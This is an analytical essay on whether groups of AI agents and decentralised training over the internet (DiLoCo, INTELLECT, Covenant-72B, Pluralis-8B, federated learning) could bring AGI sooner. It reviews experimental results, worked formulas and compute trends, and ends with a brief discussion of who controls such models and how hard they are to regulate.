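Majority voting gives one reason to expect groups of agents to do better than single agents on some problems. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering correctly, make their mistakes independently and take a majority vote. The vote is right about 84% of the time. If each agent has only a 40% chance and all the wrong answers agree, the vote is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one agent. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps them less than this calculation suggests. The calculation also covers only single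 answers, while many tasks are a series of actions in which a mistake changes the situation for the next action.

### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on six benchmarks that require such a series of actions. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Prompts and tools were the same, and groups had the same overall computing budget as single agents, so a group could outperform a single agent only by using that budget better.

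They tried four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised groups, a lead agent divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralised groups, the agents debated until they agreed. Hybrid groups had a lead agent and also let members exchange messages directly.

The average success rates depended heavily on the task. The approximate figures below follow from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report:

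| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. In one centralised group, an agent studied regulation and news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations, while the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to investigate these topics one after another and made little progress on any of them.

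The *Minecraft* tasks have few parts that are useful to divide among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up takes one step, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The group used up its budget on messages. All four kinds of group did much worse than a single agent on these tasks.

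Across all tasks and kinds of group, performance changed by an average of −0.3%, with large gains on financial analysis offsetting large losses on planning.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They can't be increases in the rate of wrong final results, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time and even doubling that rate would exceed 100%. Independent groups failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents. After accounting for other features of the groups, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between their amplification measure and success.

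Checking agents' work still seems to reduce omissions. Single agents forgot or left out something already established in 16% to 25% of cases. The rate was 8.3% in centralised groups, where a lead agent compared the other agents' work, and 24.1% in independent groups. But more communication also caused new kinds of failure. Agents in hybrid groups misunderstood messages or got in each other's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised groups.

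### Whether bigger groups do better

If a network becomes intelligent by growing, adding agents should keep helping. In the experiments it soon stopped. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents on two Google models. The weaker one did best with seven agents, while the stronger one gained little from more than five in a centralised group. The number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) followed

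T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. For ten agents the formula gives about 157 turns, 22 times as many as a single agent took. If the budget stays the same, each turn has to be much shorter. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to averages from a few small groups, so it is a poor guide to a network of thousands.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point with a different measure, the number of tokens used per agent. Groups of agents built web applications, and tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. In larger groups, coordination used more tokens than the group saved. This result concerns token use, so a larger, less efficient group might still build a better application.

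Groups also helped less when a single agent already performed well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once one agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Predictions based on this threshold were correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. However, they could no longer confirm the pattern statistically when they allowed for results from the same benchmark being similar. Six benchmarks are too few to settle the question, and two of them used only 20 tasks each.

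If the threshold is real, it weakens the case for groups as a route to AGI, because single models keep improving. The strongest models in the experiments date from 2025, and their successors presumably exceed 45% on more of these tasks. Groups could still be useful on harder tasks, where even the newest models usually fail.

### AGI spread over many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent, and calls this "patchwork AGI". Eric Drexler made the related prediction in 2019 that superintelligent abilities would come from many limited AI services rather than one all-purpose agent.

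Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a group of specialised AI agents might cover the full range of human tasks before any single agent could. Their argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which can solve difficult scientific problems but fail at easy ones. Developers give agents different tools and instructions, which makes each better at some tasks and often worse at others. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and pass on work. Businesses also have reason to use cheap specialists, since the most capable model costs more than most tasks justify.

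Tomašev and colleagues say that a group of AI agents producing a financial report has an ability that none of its members has. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a lead agent puts the report together.

The experiments by Kim and colleagues support part of this. On a very similar task, a group with a lead agent succeeded nearly twice as often as one agent with the same tools and budget. But single agents succeeded about a third of the time, so the group was mostly more reliable at something one agent could sometimes do. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a network as patchwork AGI only if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across a broad enough range of abilities. Kim and colleagues found a large gain on one of six benchmarks, which is well short of that standard.

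They also suggest that a patchwork might form without a central organiser. The results mildly support this, because decentralised groups succeeded 47.7% of the time overall and centralised ones 46.3%. Groups whose agents worked independently succeeded only 37.0% of the time, so the agents needed some way to compare their work.

The experiments give less support to the suggestion that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact. Hybrid groups took the most turns, about 44 per task compared with 7 for a single agent, and did slightly worse than centralised groups. But Tomašev and colleagues say that this growth would depend on the available computation. In a real economy, a thousand agents could use far more computation than one, and enough of it might make up for the waste. The network would then be more capable, but not necessarily a cheaper or faster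 way to reach AGI.

The central part of their argument, that specialists make up for each other's weaknesses, remains mostly untested. In most of Kim and colleagues' groups, the agents were copies of one model with different roles. In a small trial on web research, they mixed models of different strength or from different companies. Centralised mixed groups did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than groups of only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed groups did 2 points better. All the models were general-purpose, so the trial does not show what would happen if, for example, one agent had trained mainly on law and another on chemistry.

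Tomašev and colleagues also allow people to take part in the network by doing narrow expert or physical tasks that the agents assign to them. They admit that this arguably makes the idea trivial, and say that such a network would be AGI only in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the goals and organise the work. This deals with the problem of human members better than the idea of a global brain does, but the condition is hard to apply. If a network hires an engineer whenever it gets stuck, somebody has to decide whether the engineer is doing a narrow task or supplying the missing intelligence.

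Progress in single models also leaves less time for a patchwork AGI to come first. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could handle software tasks of less than three hours, and the best now reportedly manage about a working week. The financial argument may survive this progress, because businesses might still give most of their work to cheaper agents even if one model could do everything. But the agents in such a network would probably be language models running in data centres, so a patchwork AGI would be a different way of organising the main route to AGI rather than an alternative to it.

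## Training one model on computers scattered across the internet

Engineers can link many computers to train a single model, rather than linking many finished models. The best-documented series of decentralised training projects is INTELLECT, from the San Francisco start-up Prime Intellect.

### From three continents to one cluster

In late 2024 Prime Intellect and its partners took 42 days to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 machines at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, in as many as eight data centres on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines. The chips spent 83% of their time computing when all three continents took part, and 96% when all the machines were in the United States. They spent the rest waiting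 for data to cross the internet. Machines could join and leave during the run, but when 4 out of 12 dropped out together, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 was a weak model, but probably not mainly because it was trained on scattered computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that it would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. A small Alibaba model, trained conventionally at about the same time with a similar amount of computation, scored about the same.

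For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the company took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further with reinforcement learning. This suits scattered machines better, because most of them only have to run the model. Each of these downloads a copy, attempts problems and sends back the text of its attempts. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can send in a fraction of a second. A smaller group of machines uses the scored attempts to update the model. The copies can be a few updates out of date, so the machines running them can keep working while new parameters are being sent. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and those making the attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model.

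INTELLECT-3, from late 2025, is much larger, with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). Prime Intellect trained it on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, in a setup that Epoch AI describes as centralised. The company started from an existing Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base (Prime Intellect, *INTELLECT-3*). A later version had more reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and agent tasks (FriendliAI, *INTELLECT 3.1*).

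The company best known for training models on scattered computers used one cluster for INTELLECT-3, which suggests that a cluster is easier for anyone who can get one. A scattered run might also have worked, and Epoch AI expects the same methods to help with larger decentralised runs.

### Three hours for one update

In ordinary training on many machines, each machine has a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the machines average the updates they have computed, so all the copies stay identical. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full update is 140 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 megabits a second takes about three hours, whereas a whole training step inside a data centre can take seconds.

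DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind, makes these exchanges rare:

1. Every worker (a machine or a group of machines) starts with the same model and its own share of the text.
2. Each worker trains its copy for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records how far its training has moved the model.
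4. The workers average their differences over the internet.
5. An outer update moves the shared model by this average, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every worker then starts again from the result.

Leaving out the momentum, the last two steps are

Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

θ_new = θ − αΔ

where θ is the list of shared parameters at the start of the round, θᵢ is worker i's list at the end, k is the number of workers and α is the size of the outer update. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and two workers move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. If α is 1, the new value is 0.46, the average of the two copies.

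Engineers can also compress the differences by storing each number in fewer bits. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a run of 100,000 steps would need the following sending time per worker at 100 megabits a second:

| Method | Size of one exchange | Exchanges | Total sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 140 GB | 100,000 | 35 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 140 GB | 200 | 26 days |
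| Every 500 steps, at 4 bits per number | 35 GB | 200 | 6.5 days |

INTELLECT-1 used a cautious version of this method, in which the machines exchanged updates every 100 steps, using 8 bits per number. They worked separately for 38 minutes, and the exchange then typically took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States, or nearly eight minutes when they were spread worldwide.

Between exchanges the copies drift apart, and averaging them does not fully make up for this. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, eight workers did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. However, those models had at most 400 million parameters, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). Epoch AI cites later work in which going from one worker to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the computation by a third.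 If that pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything near that scale, so the actual increase could be quite different.

### Covenant-72B and its rivals

As of late 2026, the largest decentralised training run known to have finished produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 in any one round and 17 on average. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

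Anyone with the hardware could join, so the organisers had to guard against useless or copied work. Their software applied samples of the updates to the model and checked whether it then predicted text better. Participants who did well earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, much more often than in INTELLECT-1, but compressed them far more. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The rest were scaled down slightly and carried over to the next round. The compression reduced each update from 288 gigabytes, at four bytes per number, to about 2.

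Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 110 megabits a second for sending and 500 for receiving. These figures are hard to reconcile, because sending a 2-gigabyte update at 110 megabits a second takes over two minutes, and receiving updates from 19 other participants at 500 takes about ten. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip rather than each participant. If they applied to each participant, the chips would have been busy about two thirds of the time, not the reported 94.5%.

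The quality of the model is easier to check, because its parameters are public. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, Lidin and colleagues found:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Where it trained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% |
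| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched two older models of similar size on some tests but did slightly worse than both on others. Its developers may have had better training text than Meta had for Llama 2 in 2023. Consilience did no better than guessing, despite its 40 billion parameters. Its developer, Nous Research, treated the run mainly as a test of the method, and the company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a move "from provability to performance".

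Two other projects have involved more parameters but were only demonstrations. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 separate chips in five American data centres. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run used about 1/700 of the computation used for Covenant-72B. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes only a plan for a much larger run, so it is not evidence that the method works at that size.

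### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo reduces communication but not memory use, because every worker has to hold the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs over a terabyte. Cruz estimates that a machine able to take part in the Covenant run costs about $50 an hour to rent, a price that excludes nearly everyone.

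Engineers can instead divide the model's layers into stages and put each stage on a different machine. Text passes through the machines in order, and corrections travel back. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. They divided it into seven stages and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Several machines held copies of each stage, and every 20 steps these machines averaged a random 5% of their parameters in the background.

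Contributors connected 330 machines over the 40-day run. Machines joined and left more than 600 times, but the network still processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s.

The organisers admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time and ran 44 more themselves, including all those for the first and last stages. Just over half of the outside machines had gaming cards. The median outside machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits a second, which suggests that many were servers rather than home computers. An earlier run by Pluralis, the company behind the project, used over 1,700 consumer-grade cards to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

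### Phones that train on their own data

DiLoCo is a variant of federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 to train on data that stay on people's phones. A server sends the current model to a selection of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the changed parameters, which the server averages:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the list of parameters from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone and n is the total across all phones. If a phone with 100 examples returns 0.2 for some parameter and one with 300 examples returns 0.6, the new value is 0.5.

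Google has used this method to improve the next-word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Hospitals use it to train models on patients' records without sharing the records. In a 2021 study, 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, and it was on average 16% more accurate than models trained at a single site.

These models are small. An early version of Google's keyboard model had about 1.4 million parameters, while a model with 70 billion is 50,000 times larger. A phone that could spare 4 gigabytes for training could hold at most about 250 million parameters, before storing any intermediate results. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent decentralised methods based on federated learning still make each machine train the entire model.

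Supporters' argument about data is stronger than their argument about computing power. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) cites a projection that public data will no longer meet the needs of language-model training by 2028, and phones hold a great deal of private text. It is unclear whether that text, most of which is probably everyday messages, would teach a model much that public text doesn't. Networks that pay people for the use of their phones currently use them for work other than training. *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (Comben, 2026) reports that one such network, Acurast, has about 40,000 phones active on an average day, doing jobs such as collecting web pages and running already trained models.

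### Robots and cars that pool experience

Robots can also benefit from pooling what they learn. In 2016 Google researchers had two robot arms practise opening a door while sharing their experience. The pair learned to do it reliably in about two and a half hours, while a single arm needed more than four. In 2023 Google DeepMind and university laboratories combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data, a model trained on the combined recordings succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' existing methods. In laboratories that already had plenty of data, only a much larger model benefited from the pooling.

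Tesla pools the experience of its cars in a similar way. The cars upload selected video clips, the company trains a network on them in its data centres, and the cars download the result. Tesla does not appear to have published an experiment that isolates how much the additional cars help.

The 2023 robot project and Tesla both collect experience from many places and train on it in one place. This is usually sensible, since a useful clip is much smaller than a full set of parameters. The gains are in opening doors, handling objects and driving, so they are evidence that fleets contribute to robotics, not that they bring AGI sooner.

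### How far behind the largest runs

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest centralised ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031 if both trends continued.

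Epoch AI is optimistic that engineers can solve the communication problem, but less sure that decentralised projects can attract enough machines. It uses two earlier networks as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days of training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than they were. The Bitcoin comparison is generous, because miners can estimate what their machines will earn, while nobody knows what a share in a decentralised language model would be worth.

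So far, the 2026 data fall well short of the trend of 20-fold growth a year. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. The two were announced about 16 months apart, which implies growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than that of the largest runs overall. No larger decentralised run seems to have finished by late 2026, although the 20-fold rate would have meant a 400-fold increase in the two years after INTELLECT-1. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one big project could change the estimate. But early growth was easier because the first runs were tiny. If decentralised runs and the largest runs overall both keep growing fivefold a year, decentralised training will never catch up.

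### Linked data centres or household computers

Decentralised training can also mean that one company links several of its own data centres. This approach has very different prospects from community projects that train over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates the two, and *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) makes a similar distinction.

The main reason to link data centres is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that supplying five gigawatts in one place is hard, and that spreading the demand over several counties or states is easier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Over a private fibre connection carrying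 10 terabits a second, the 140-gigabyte update that takes a home user three hours would take about a tenth of a second. The owner of the data centres can also install the same chips everywhere and doesn't have to guard against cheating participants.

Linking existing centres is harder when their equipment differs. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained across two European supercomputers, LUMI and Snellius. Their effective combined throughput was 55,000 tokens a second, compared with 192,000 in centralised training. When every site must process the same amount of text in each round, the faster chips sit idle until the slowest finish.

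The evidence strongly favours linked data centres over household computers. At the pace of the Pluralis-8B run, training a model that needed a thousand times Covenant-72B's computation would take about 1,700 years. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips worldwide, with only about 300,000 in the largest data centres. Most of the rest belong to companies with their own uses for them, though, and the leading developers can afford to build more efficient clusters. Linking large sites could bring AGI somewhat sooner if local power supplies became the main limit on training, but there is no comparable case for household devices.

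### Who trains the model

Community training affects who controls a model more than what it can do. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are conventional language models trained on web text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B "basically a standard LLM" that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with open models, but the test results support his assessment.

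Distributed training lets a group without a large data centre train such a model. Pluralis also wants contributors to own the model together. In its system, no contributor ever holds all the parameters, so nobody can copy the model and leave. The company still runs the service that admits machines, and it can remove a contributor by refusing to renew its credentials.

Training a model on scattered computers could make AI harder to regulate. Many proposals rely on the largest training runs needing huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Those rules would not catch a run spread over hundreds of small sites, and once the model's parameters were public, nobody could recall them. For now, models trained this way are roughly as capable as the ones Meta gave away in 2023.
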